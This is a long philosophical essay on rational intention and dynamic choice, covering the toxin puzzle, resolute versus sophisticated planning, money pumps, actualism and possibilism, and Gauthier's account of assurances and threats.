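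In Levy's version of the argument, the woman will have no good reason to drink in the afternoon, because drinking then cannot affect whether she wins the money, and the pain will give her a good reason not to. She knows this at midnight, and she cannot intend to do something she recognises as fundamentally irrational. Levy notes that the last step could instead be that she cannot intend to do what she knows she will not do. The two versions give the same answer for most people, but they differ for someone who expects to drink without having any reason to.

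Mele invented such a person, a man called Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks every non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him, by disguising it or making him drink it in his sleep. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted knows that he will drink the toxin whatever he intends. He does not care whether he drinks it intentionally, so he might as well form the intention and win the million. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and he will have no reason to give this one up in the afternoon, because he would still end up drinking the toxin. Ted can therefore expect to drink it intentionally, even though he has no reason to drink it.

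If Ted can form the intention, Kavka was wrong to say that every intention must rest on reasons for the act. Mele argues that an ordinary person cannot intend to drink because her lack of reasons to drink convinces her that she will not even try. Ted has no more reason to drink than she does, but he is not convinced that he won't try.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can intend what is going to happen anyway. Mele answers that Ted still controls whether he drinks intentionally, and Rudy-Hiller gives a more realistic example. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, is listening to a talk and knows she will start cursing involuntarily within a minute. She decides to curse now, perhaps to gain a sense of control. She curses intentionally, although she could not have avoided cursing for long.

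Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can win, but offers a different explanation. He distinguishes reasons that justify an act from motives that explain why someone does it. A weak-willed person may intend to do something she thinks is unjustified, as long as some motive would make sense of her doing it. On his account, a person cannot intend an act if she believes she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. Ted will have such a motive, because he has formed an intention to drink and has no reason to drop it. The ordinary woman would have no answer if she asked herself in the afternoon why she was drinking.

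This account deals well with weakness of will, but it is not clearly more fundamental than Mele's. Rudy-Hiller accepts that people sometimes do things merely because they have decided to, so the woman could try to answer, "because I decided to". This would not help her at midnight, because she expects to abandon the decision once she has the money, whereas Ted expects his to last. Both accounts therefore depend on whether a person can expect her intention to last, and they differ less than they first appear to.

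Ted's case also bears on the linking principle. Mele thinks that Ted's intention at midnight is rational, but that drinking in the afternoon is neither positively rational nor positively irrational. Rudy-Hiller thinks this casts doubt on the principle. But Mintoff defines an act as rational if the agent has at least as much reason to do it as any alternative. Ted's only alternative to drinking intentionally is drinking unintentionally, which is just as unpleasant. Drinking intentionally is therefore rational by this definition, so the case does not contradict the linking principle.

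The woman's inability to intend to drink does not settle the dispute between Gauthier and the standard view. She expects to do what looks best in the afternoon, so she is convinced that she will not drink. She would not be convinced of this if she believed that rationally planning to drink made drinking rational, and expected to act on that belief. According to Levy, Gauthier's side holds that drinking is rational and infers that she can intend to do it, while Kavka's side holds that it is irrational and infers that she cannot. Neither side can appeal to her ability or inability without first saying what it is rational for her to do in the afternoon.

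### Side bets and promises to oneself

She could also try to give herself a reason to drink. In Kavka's story, her son suggests making an irrevocable promise to someone else, or signing away all her assets to her least favourite political party if she does not drink. A smaller penalty would also work. Suppose she signs a contract to pay 5,000 dollars if she refuses to drink. In the afternoon she will drink, because the illness costs her only 1,000 dollars. Since she knows this at midnight, she can sincerely intend to drink, and she will end up with 999,000 dollars.

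This altered case satisfies all three claims, because drinking is now the best option in the afternoon. But the billionaire's terms prohibit new incentives like this one, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. Mele makes the restriction explicit by supposing that she must form the intention while convinced that she will have no reason to drink. The restriction is fair because the puzzle is about whether the benefit of an intention can justify it without reasons for the act.

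The case of Ted's brother Fred shows why Kavka had to exclude forgetting. Fred arranges to slip the toxin into his own afternoon tea and then forget that it is there. At midnight he intends to drink the toxin unintentionally the next day, although he has no reason to drink it. Mele says this is a genuine intention, but Fred does not win the money because he has broken the rules.

In ordinary life, people can make such arrangements. Rudy-Hiller imagines an academic, Myrna, who checks her e-mail every five minutes and cannot form reliable intentions about meeting deadlines. She installs an application that blocks her e-mail for several hours and that she cannot remove. She can then plan her work with confidence, even though she knows her plan depends on a device that bypasses her judgement.

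A promise to oneself might achieve the same thing without outside help. If forming the intention amounts to promising herself that she will drink, she may be obliged to keep the promise even after the money arrives. Kavka allows that this could work for someone who took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but his character is not like that.

Levy argues that the promise would not create a moral obligation. She made it purely to get rich, and refusing to drink would not wrong anybody else. It would not wrong her earlier self either, since that self wanted the million, which she now has. At most, the promise creates a practical obligation to serve her own interests overall. But once she has the money, not drinking serves those interests better because it saves her a day of pain.

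Levy's argument against a moral obligation is convincing, at least if the promise adds nothing to the original intention. His argument against a practical obligation will not persuade everyone, because he compares drinking in the afternoon with not drinking then, as the standard view says she should. Gauthier would compare the whole course of intending and drinking with the course of doing neither. Still, calling the intention a promise does not help Gauthier's case, because he would need an independent argument for comparing whole courses.

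### Autonomous effects in a decision tree

Decision theorists often represent choices over time as a tree, in which each complete path is a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in a payoff. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (2007), van Hees and Roy showed that such a tree normally leaves out autonomous effects, because the payoff depends only on the path. They replaced the usual payoff π(h), where h is a path, with ρ(h, p), which also depends on the agent's plan p. Plans have autonomous effects if two plans, p and p′, can lead along the same path h but ρ(h, p) ≠ ρ(h, p′).

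Van Hees and Roy illustrate this with two bombers from Bratman's work. One wants to kill the children in a school to terrorise the enemy. The other wants to destroy a munitions plant, and knows the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. If both drop their bombs, they follow the same path in a tree whose only choices are to bomb or not. But the first bomber may be more likely to face prosecution for war crimes. To distinguish their plans, van Hees and Roy add a chance event at the start that determines whether the school is empty. The second bomber would bomb either way, whereas the first would bomb only if the children were there.

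The toxin case needs a further change, because the woman also has to decide whether to form an intention. Van Hees and Roy add forming the intention to the tree as a separate move. They then impose two requirements on an ideal agent who plans every step in advance. Her plan must have the highest expected payoff, and if it includes forming an intention to do something, it must also include doing it. On the prices used above, no plan meets both requirements. Forming the intention and then not drinking has the highest payoff, 1,000,000 dollars, but it violates the consistency requirement. Forming the intention and drinking is consistent but worth only 999,000 dollars, and not forming the intention is consistent but worth nothing.

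The same conflict can arise in cases that don't involve a billionaire. Van Hees and Roy prove that whenever an agent can form an intention to do one thing and later choose to do another, some assignment of payoffs makes the requirements incompatible. They assign a payoff of 1 to the paths on which the agent forms the intention and then does the other thing, and 0 to all other paths, so the best plan is always inconsistent. This shows that the conflict is possible in any such case, but not that it is common. They suggest that it also arises when people exchange favours. Someone who needs help today may benefit from intending to return the favour next week, but once she has received the help, returning it only leaves her worse off.

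Their model assumes that an agent can form an intention just by choosing to, which Kavka denies. The consistency requirement is weaker than the linking principle, since it concerns what the agent plans to do, not whether doing it would be rational. If she ruled out inconsistent plans before comparing payoffs, she would choose to form the intention and drink. But she would have to choose again in the afternoon, when not drinking would be worth 1,000 dollars more.

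## Choosing a plan when one will choose again later

The woman in the toxin puzzle chooses at midnight and again in the afternoon. Most planners are in a similar position, because they can settle on a whole course of action at the outset but have to carry it out one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices made this way may serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

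In a decision tree, each point where the agent chooses is a node, and the lines leading out of it are her options. Decision theorists disagree about how much an agent at one node should care about her choices at the others.

### Six tomorrow or ten the day after

Suppose an agent can have 6 units of money tomorrow or 10 the day after. She values anything immediate in full and anything later at half, however much later it comes. Today the options are worth 3 and 5 to her, so she would like to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will be immediate, so the options will be worth 6 and 5, and she will prefer the 6. She can pay 1 unit today to commit herself to waiting, perhaps by signing an agreement that delays the payment.

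A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will follow it. Today, waiting without binding herself is worth 5, while binding herself is worth only 5 − 1 = 4. She therefore keeps her 1 and plans to wait, but tomorrow she takes the 6 instead.

A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, starting from the last node and working back. She predicts that tomorrow she will take the 6, which is worth 3 today. Binding herself is worth 4 after the price, so she pays. She would pay up to 2 to be bound. If the price were higher, she would leave the choice open and take the 6, as she predicted.

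A resolute chooser plans to wait, pays nothing, and waits tomorrow because that was her plan, although by then the 6 looks better.

| Chooser | Today | Tomorrow | Receives | Value as judged today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait | Takes the 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Pays 1 to bind herself | Has no choice left | 10, less the 1 paid | 4 |
| Resolute | Plans to wait | Waits | 10 | 5 |

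The economist Robert Strotz analysed agents like this in 1955. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, discusses Strotz's distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice and notes that much of Strotz's technical work concerns people who overvalue the near future relative to the distant future. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, separates myopic from naive choice. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she would make, while a naive chooser at least compares whole plans.

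Impatience alone does not cause the problem. If the agent halved the value of a reward for every day of delay, the 6 would be worth 3 today and the 10 would be worth 2.5. Tomorrow they would be worth 6 and 5. She would prefer the 6 on both days, and all three choosers would take it. Naive and sophisticated choosers can also agree when tastes change. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which both adopt the same plan.

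### The price of sophistication

Sophisticated choice looks worse when the agent has no easy way to bind himself. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a TV show during a coffee break. At the start of the break, he prefers one episode to none, and none to two, since a second would stop him finishing his work. After the first episode he will prefer to watch another, and after the second he will wish he had stopped at one. If he is sophisticated, he predicts that he would watch the second episode and concludes that his real choice is between none and two. He therefore watches nothing, even though he prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break.

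A resolute chooser watches one episode and goes back to work, as planned. This illustrates McClennen's main argument for resolute choice, that sophisticated agents either give up benefits or use resources to secure them, while a resolute agent gets the same benefits without doing either. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he applied the argument to society. People benefit from practices whose rules constrain them, but on the standard theory of rational choice a rule can only be a maxim, so they have to accept a second-best outcome.

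The 2017 chapter on temptation objects that "best" needs a standard. If the standard is the agent's preferences, it changes when they change. After one episode, the viewer most prefers to watch two in all, so a strategy of stopping at one is not best by his preferences throughout. Likewise, in the discounting example, waiting is better by 2 today and worse by 1 tomorrow. The objection is less damaging to the comparison between one episode and none, because the viewer's preference between those never changes. But that stable preference is not much help to him after the first episode, when he can no longer watch none and has to choose between one and two.

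### Should only what lies ahead matter?

Tomorrow the resolute chooser could meet a stranger who has the same preferences and the same two options but never made a plan. The stranger would take the 6, but the resolute chooser would wait. By waiting, she would violate separability, which Gustafsson states as the principle that whether an option at a node is rational does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent cannot reach from that node.

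The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 for a principle of this kind on the grounds that, if choices matter because of what they bring about, an agent should consider only what she can still bring about. She should therefore choose at each node as she would if the tree had started there. Gustafsson defends separability, which is weaker than Hammond's full principle, partly by comparing lost opportunities to sunk costs. An agent cannot recover an option she has turned down by letting it influence her next choice, just as someone who bought a ticket for a dull film cannot get the money back by sitting through it.

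Gustafsson also asks how being resolute is supposed to work, and finds each answer in the literature inadequate. He calls it irrational for the agent to wait tomorrow if she still prefers the 6, taking into account everything she cares about. A defender can reply that by waiting she does better than if she had never made the plan. Gustafsson answers that tomorrow the alternative to waiting is taking the 6, which she prefers.

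Perhaps making the plan changes her preferences, so that tomorrow she wants to wait. Waiting is then easy, but only because she has given up the preferences that caused the problem, so her success does not vindicate them. Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to take the 6. Adopting it then binds her, and the tree should show it as a separate option, possibly with lower payoffs. Odysseus, for example, could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were different options.

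She might instead care about keeping to her plans. Her options tomorrow would then be getting 10 and keeping her plan, or getting 6 and breaking it. She might then prefer to wait without violating separability. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

Mark Machina, an economist, offered a case in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although the rest of the decision tree contains the same two options as before. Gustafsson attributes this preference to the mother's concern for fairness. Giving Benjamin the treat after Abigail has won the toss is a different outcome from giving it to him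 after he has won, so her preference is about what lies ahead.

The replies about changed preferences and lost abilities are convincing, because in both cases the agent no longer faces the original problem. The objection that she would be acting against her preferences is less convincing, because it holds only if her preferences at the moment of action settle what is rational, which McClennen denies. The mother's case also shows how much the dispute depends on how outcomes are described. If fairness can be part of an outcome, a defender of separability needs an argument, not just a definition, for excluding faithfulness to a plan.

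Separability allows an agent to remember her plan and judge that it has no bearing on her choice. She can also use her memory to learn about what lies ahead, for example that a friend is relying on her. Separability only prevents her from giving weight to past choices that make no difference to what lies ahead. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is therefore not quite right to complain that separability treats people as if they had no memory.

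### Paying for what one could keep

The main test of separability is the money pump, a trap in which someone's preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

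She has a cup with one lump and knows that a waiter will make up to three offers. First, she can pay ten cents to keep her cup and end the offers. If she refuses, she can swap it for a cup with two lumps, and if she refuses that, for a cup with three. Suppose she would rather pay the ten cents than drink the cup with two lumps. She predicts that she would accept the last swap, because she prefers three lumps to one. The second offer would therefore be a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So at the first offer she is choosing between one lump for ten cents and two lumps for nothing, and she pays. She could have kept her cup for free by refusing every offer.

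As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, backward induction often relies on the doubtful assumption that an agent would still trust herself to be rational after doing something irrational. The coffee case avoids this assumption because the recommended choice, paying at once, ends the sequence. Their argument therefore requires her to trust her later rationality only at points she could reach without making a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, also do without the assumption in an argument against people who favour or avoid gambles because the odds are unknown.

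A resolute drinker can plan to refuse all three offers and then do so. McClennen's side can therefore blame the loss of the ten cents on separability. Gustafsson instead blames the circular preferences, since an agent without them would not need to be resolute to keep her money. His explanation is more plausible in this case, because the preferences look odd even before the waiter appears. It is harder to accept for the television viewer, whose preferences at any one moment are orderly.

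### Never take what is worse than something already turned down

A milder departure from separability might help people whose preferences are incomplete. Orthodox decision theory assumes that, of any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer who clearly prefers gaining an apple and an orange to gaining nothing, but has no settled preference about some trades of one fruit for the other. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference can remain when one option is slightly improved. A traveller who finds two trains equally convenient will choose whichever comes with a free coffee, but someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange may still be unable to when the apple is slightly better.

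Suppose such a person has a good apple and can keep it or trade it for a choice between a bruised apple and an orange. She prefers the good apple to the bruised one, but has no preference between the orange and either apple. Trading the good apple does not seem wrong, because she might take the orange. Taking the bruised apple afterwards does not seem wrong either, because she does not prefer the orange to it. But if she does both, she ends up with the bruised apple when she could have kept the good one.

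One proposed rule is never to take an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, she must take the orange once she has given up the good apple. If her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, the rule never makes her take the less preferred of two options. It restricts her choice between them only when she prefers neither to the other. The rule needs an exception for cases in which every remaining option is worse than one she has turned down.

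Gustafsson rejects this way of looking back. By the time she chooses between the bruised apple and the orange, the good apple is gone, and she does not prefer the orange. He thinks she should instead regret giving up the good apple. He therefore recommends precaution at that earlier choice. She should keep the good apple because giving it up could lead to something worse and could not lead to anything she prefers.

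But he also shows that a cautious agent with incomplete preferences can be made to pay. Suppose she has an apple and will receive up to four offers, each of which ends the sequence if she accepts:

1. Pay ten cents and keep the apple.
2. Pay twenty cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay ten cents.

These sums are too small to make her prefer one fruit to the other, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If she refuses the third, she might end up paying for an orange she could have had free, and she cannot get anything she prefers to the free orange. She would therefore accept the third offer. At the second, she might pay twenty cents or refuse and go on to get the orange. If she refuses the first, she might end up paying twenty cents instead of ten, and again she cannot get anything she prefers. She therefore pays the ten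 cents, although she could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four offers.

Someone who follows the backward-looking rule will not pay twenty cents for the apple after refusing to pay ten, and will not pay for an orange after refusing a free one. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and she ends up with an apple or an orange at no cost.

Gustafsson objects to a similar proposal, that people should stick to a plan unless they prefer not to, and his objection applies here too. She had ruled out a ten-cent orange only because she could get one free. At the fourth offer she no longer can, so it is hard to see why paying would be irrational. This is a good argument against treating the rule as a requirement, but it does not show that following the rule is a mistake. A person who knows that she follows it will not lose her ten cents. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because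 he is asking whether the preferences are rational, not whether someone who has them can avoid exploitation. But for a person with incomplete preferences who wants to know how to act, avoiding exploitation is reason enough to adopt the rule.

### Professor Procrastinate

A sophisticated chooser disregards plans that she could carry out but would not. Moral philosophers disagree about whether this is legitimate. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces it to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get mediocre comments and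 a second-rate offer. If she agrees but does not write the review, the student will get no offer. The professor could write it, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take. Actualists think she should decline, because things would in fact go better if she declined than if she agreed. She can agree, and once she has agreed she can write, and both sides can accept this. They disagree about whether agreeing and writing is an option that should count when she decides how to answer the student.

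The strongest evidence against possibilism comes from cases where failure would be a disaster. According to the theory, the professor ought to agree even though she will not write, however badly the student would suffer as a result. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if she is not going to write. They add that she ought to agree, but a friend who knows her habits ought to advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to an adult dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If many lives depend on the child turning right, the adult should not tell him to turn right, although the child ought to do so.

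Possibilism is also hard to accept where only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard imagines Smith, who would be best off buying a plane ticket and flying, but who is afraid of flying and would not board. It seems foolish to tell her to buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman answers that boarding is under her control, so she ought to buy the ticket and board. That explains why she would be to blame for wasting the money, but it gives her little help in deciding whether to buy the ticket.

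Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people too easily, since the professor's laziness seems to excuse her from helping. In its simplest form, it also gives her two obligations she cannot both meet. She ought to decline, because declining has better results than agreeing would. But she also ought to agree and write, because doing both has better results than declining. Holly Smith and Jordan Howard Sobel formulated their versions of actualism to avoid this conflict.

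Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two older views. Cohen examines one, called securitism, alongside them in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Securitists count a course of action as an option now only if the agent can ensure, through her present intentions and other attitudes, that she will complete it. Suppose the professor would write the review if she firmly resolved today to do it, but is about to agree without resolving anything. A securitist can tell her to make the resolution and agree. If no resolution she could make today would last, she should decline.

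Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend hybridism, which distinguishes two kinds of "ought". An agent morally ought to do the best she could, but what she practically ought to do takes her shortcomings into account. It may be something wrong that she does now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. This explains the appeal of both sides, but she still has to know which "ought" to follow when they conflict. In deciding what to tell the student, she follows the practical one.

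Securitism gives the clearest account of which plans are open to someone who will choose again later. In the discounting example, if an agent's plan to wait would last until tomorrow, she can get the 10 without paying anything. If she would abandon the plan by then, she can get the 10 only by paying to be bound, however much she admires people who keep to their plans. Whether she can be resolute is therefore partly a fact about her, and she has to discover it before she knows her options.

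### Predicting one's own choices

Discovering this means predicting her own conduct, and some philosophers think an agent should decide what she will do, not forecast it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a person's estimate of how likely she is to choose an option cannot help her decide whether to choose it. In White's example, from *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, someone lying in bed thinks she will probably stay there, which gives her no reason either to stay or to get up. White accepts the argument but points out that it covers only the choice a person is making now. The professor can still use a prediction about next week's writing to decide how to answer the student today.

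Berislav Marušić raised a broader objection, that a person who predicts what she will freely do treats something that is up to her as if it were not, and so evades responsibility for it. White answers with the case of a woman who ought to call her mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but expects from experience that she would say something cruel once they were talking. She could send an e-mail instead, which would be a little cold. In predicting her cruelty, she accepts that she cannot settle now whether she would be kind on the call, because she would abandon any resolution she made beforehand. She can still admit that the cruel words would be her own choice and her own fault.

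If predictions are allowed, one might treat them like any other evidence. Suppose the first-rate job offer is worth 10, the second-rate offer 6, and no offer 0. If the professor will write the review with probability *p*, agreeing has an expected value of 10*p*, so she should agree if *p* is above 0.6. Jackson has defended this approach. It treats her weakness in the same way as the chance that the post will lose her letter.

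White thinks this makes it too easy to profit from one's own faults. In one of his cases, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret, expecting him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will amuse some popular people he wants to impress. Given his prediction, telling now may have the higher expected value. Yet Pierre seems to be using his disloyalty as an excuse, whereas the woman who sends the e-mail is trying to limit the harm her temper would do.

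White explains the difference by comparing the best course, the second-best, and the worst, which is to start on the best and fail to finish. Some reasons for preferring the second-best course to the worst are also reasons for preferring it to the best. White excludes these because the agent would have had to set them aside if she were better or stronger. Impressing people is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now rather than later, but it is equally a reason to tell it rather than keep it, and loyalty already outweighs it. Sparing her mother's feelings is a reason for the woman to send an e-mail rather than risk a cruel call, but it is not a reason against a kind call.

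Under this constraint, the professor may plan around her laziness by declining, so that the student can get comments from somebody else. She may not count the evenings she would keep free as a reason to decline, because she would have had to give them up to write the review. This seems right, and it answers much of the complaint that actualism lets her off too easily.

White is less sure about a smoker, Patty, who has decided to quit but keeps her last pack because she will probably start again and cigarettes are expensive. The constraint does not rule out keeping the pack to save ten dollars, since that is compatible with quitting for good. But having cigarettes in the house makes her more likely to smoke. Comparing expected values may be enough to explain her mistake, because even a slightly better chance of quitting could be worth more than the pack. White is also inclined to think that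 someone committed to a difficult plan should give priority to making it succeed over limiting the losses if it fails. Patty's prediction that she may relapse would then be a reason to throw the cigarettes away, just as the discounter's prediction that she will take the 6 is a reason to pay 1 today.

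## Judging an action by the whole course it belongs to

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argued that those later choices may themselves be mistaken. He thought that if her way of making decisions rules out courses of action that would serve her better, she should change how she decides, and that the acts that follow from the change are rational.

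Gauthier starts with an agent who aims to make her life go as well as possible. The aim need not be selfish, since she may care about other people. Gauthier thought that, even judged by this aim, she does not always have most reason to do whatever will make her life go best from then on. The standard view, applied to this aim, implies that she does, which is a natural assumption.

### Two farmers

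Gauthier adapted his main example from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they worked together on both harvests. The neighbour will help him next week only if she expects him to help her afterwards. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no future harvests to share and no reputation to protect, and he has no particular affection for her.

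Suppose that he gains 10 from her help and loses 6 if he returns it. He gets 0 if he harvests alone, 4 if he accepts her help and returns it, and 10 if he accepts it and then reneges. Once she has helped him, he would only lose 6 by returning the help, so he will renege if he always does what is best for him from then on. She knows this, so she leaves him to harvest alone.

The farmer cannot trick her, because he is a poor deceiver and she is a good judge of sincerity. He needs to give her a sincere assurance. Gauthier meant by this something more than a statement of intention but less than a promise, because he wanted to keep morality out of the argument. But the farmer cannot sincerely assure her that he will do something if he knows he will have conclusive reason not to.

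The farmer could give a sincere assurance now and break it later. But he cannot choose to do both, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it, so he cannot plan to get the 10. The best whole course of action he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it, which is worth 4. Gauthier concluded that returning the help is rational because it belongs to this course.

One might object that 0 is the best a rational person can get in the farmer's position, just as a poor liar cannot get the 10 that a better liar could. Gauthier replied that being rational does not limit what people can do in the way that lacking a talent does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her according to her reasons, and the farmer could help if he had sufficient reason to. If acting on his reasons gets him 0 when he could have had 4, he has probably misjudged his reasons.

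This reply is not enough, because Gauthier also accepted that a person's beliefs about what is rational affect which assurances she can give. A farmer who thinks that returning the help would be irrational cannot give a sincere assurance, so the course worth 4 is unavailable to him. Gauthier still had to show that the farmer's belief about returning the help is wrong.

### Counting the acts that a way of deciding makes possible

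Gauthier did so by answering an imaginary objector, who wants the farmer to get the help but thinks it is irrational to return it. The objector first says that the farmer has a reason to return the help, because doing so belongs to the best course, but that saving the 6 is a stronger reason. If so, the farmer already knows that he will have sufficient reason to renege, and he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help. The objector then suggests that the whole course matters more before the first harvest and saving the 6 matters more afterwards. But the farmer can foresee that saving the 6 will be decisive when the time comes, so he still cannot give that assurance.

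The objector has a better reply. He can say that returning the help is irrational, but that the farmer would benefit from convincing himself it is rational. The farmer would then be sincere and end up with 4, even though his belief would be false. Gauthier noted that this objector might be the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Gauthier thought this reply is attractive because people compare action with belief. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone reached it, so a useful belief can still be false. The objector assumes that acts have a similar standard, which Gauthier called "success". An act is successful if it is part of the best life still open to the agent at the time. On this assumption, a way of deliberating is good if it leads to successful acts.

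Gauthier saw no reason to accept this standard. The agent wants her life to go well, and her way of deliberating affects her life through the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. A farmer who honours worthwhile assurances loses 6 at the second harvest, but only such a farmer could have gained 10 at the first. Gauthier held that a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves the agent's aim, counting all its effects, and that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

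This is a two-tier theory, because it uses results to assess ways of deliberating and then uses those ways of deliberating to assess particular acts. Gauthier admitted that the objector's position is consistent, but complained that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose when another account would avoid this.

### Which commitments bind

Gauthier's rule for when a past commitment limits what an agent may do is based on what he called intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier acts if she could have performed each of them intentionally while consciously intending this one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket to Boston, because a person could buy a ticket with no intention of using it. Refusing to help is incompatible with the farmer's earlier assurance, because nobody could give a sincere assurance while intending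 to break it.

The simplest rule is that an agent should do whatever is best among the acts compatible with everything she has already done. But suppose a man sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. The meeting hardly matters, and breaking the promise would only slightly inconvenience the other person. The rule forbids him to break the promise, though doing so is surely rational.

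Gauthier next considered a rule under which only rational earlier acts are binding. The careless promise was not rational, so under this rule it does not bind. But suppose a buyer offers 100 dollars for an object when he should know that its owner would accept 50. Offering so much was irrational, so the rule lets him take the object and pay nothing if he can get away with it. Gauthier rejected this result for a non-moral reason. The owner would be foolish to deal with the buyer if she knew that he would pay only when he still thought his offer was the best he could have made.

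Suppose the object is worth 120 dollars to the buyer. If he pays 100 dollars he gains 20, whereas with no offer he gains nothing. He could have gained 70 by offering 50, but Gauthier thought the right comparison was with making no offer. He held that an assurance is foolish only if the agent would have done better to give none. The promise to meet is foolish in this sense, but the offer of 100 dollars is not. It is therefore rational to honour an assurance if the agent expects, when the time comes, that honouring it will leave her better off than if she had given none. The farmer's assurance passes this test, since 4 is more than 0, and so does the woman's intention in the toxin puzzle.

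The test compares *C*, how well the agent expects to do if she chooses the best act compatible with her commitment, with *N*, how well she would have expected to do if she had made no commitment.

- If *C* ≥ *N*, she should choose the best act compatible with her commitment.
- If *C* < *N*, the commitment no longer restricts her, and she should choose the best of all the acts open to her.

She cannot now choose *N*, because she cannot undo the commitment. The commitment only determines which options she should consider. She may still have reason to honour a foolish commitment, for example if the damage to her reputation from breaking it would outweigh what she would save.

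Gauthier also thought that an agent cannot sincerely commit herself while planning to consider breaking the commitment later. If she plans to renege should that look best, her assurance is as empty as if she already intended to renege.

The test gives odd results when something unrelated goes wrong. Suppose the farmer injures himself during the joint harvest, which leaves him 5 worse off. If he honours his assurance, he ends up with 4 − 5 = −1, less than the 0 he would have had without it. Under the test, he therefore need not return the help, although he received all the help he wanted and gained more from it than he would lose by returning it. An anonymous referee raised a problem of this kind, and Gauthier left it for another occasion.

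### Why threats are different

Gauthier's new test led him to doubt his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He used another story about farmers to illustrate the difference between assurances and threats.

Two farms share a lane to the public road, and their owners have always split its upkeep equally. One farmer now proposes to stop contributing, knowing that the other needs the lane and would maintain it alone. The second farmer wants to threaten to let it fall into disrepair. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to him and its upkeep costs 6. He gets 10 − 3 = 7 if they share the work, 10 − 6 = 4 if he does it all, and 0 if nobody does it.

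If he makes the threat and it fails, carrying it out will leave him with 0, but he would have had 4 if he had never made it. The threat therefore fails the test, and since he knows this in advance, he cannot sincerely make it. Assurances are different because a person normally has to honour one only after it has worked. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help has already benefited from his assurance, whereas someone who has to carry out a threat has gained nothing from making it.

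Under Gauthier's earlier theory, the second farmer would have asked only whether the threat was reasonable given what he knew when he made it. If it had a 90 per cent chance of working, its expected value was 0.90 × 7 + 0.10 × 0 = 6.3, which is more than 4. On this view, he should therefore carry out the threat if it fails. Gauthier came to reject this because the farmer, who had believed that threatening was his best course, knows after the threat fails that it was not.

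This argument depends on what the farmer originally believed. If he believed the threat would work, he was wrong, but if he believed it was a good bet, its failure does not show that he was wrong, because good bets sometimes lose. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) makes a similar point on behalf of the earlier theory, whose followers would carry out a threat as long as they still thought they had been right about the odds.

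### Risky assurances and policies

The objection to threats also applies to some assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if his neighbour does not help him. If they help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0. Exchanging help has an expected value of 0.80 × 8 + 0.20 × 0 = 6.4, so he would like to assure her that he will return her help. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5 by giving no assurance, so under the test he would not have to honour it.

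The most he can sincerely offer is to help her if he is lucky. She gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he does not, and 9 if she never helps him. His conditional offer is worth 0.80 × 10 = 8 to her, so she turns it down. An unconditional assurance would have made both of them better off in expectation, but the farmer cannot give one under Gauthier's test. MacIntosh observes that such an assurance has the same structure as a threat.

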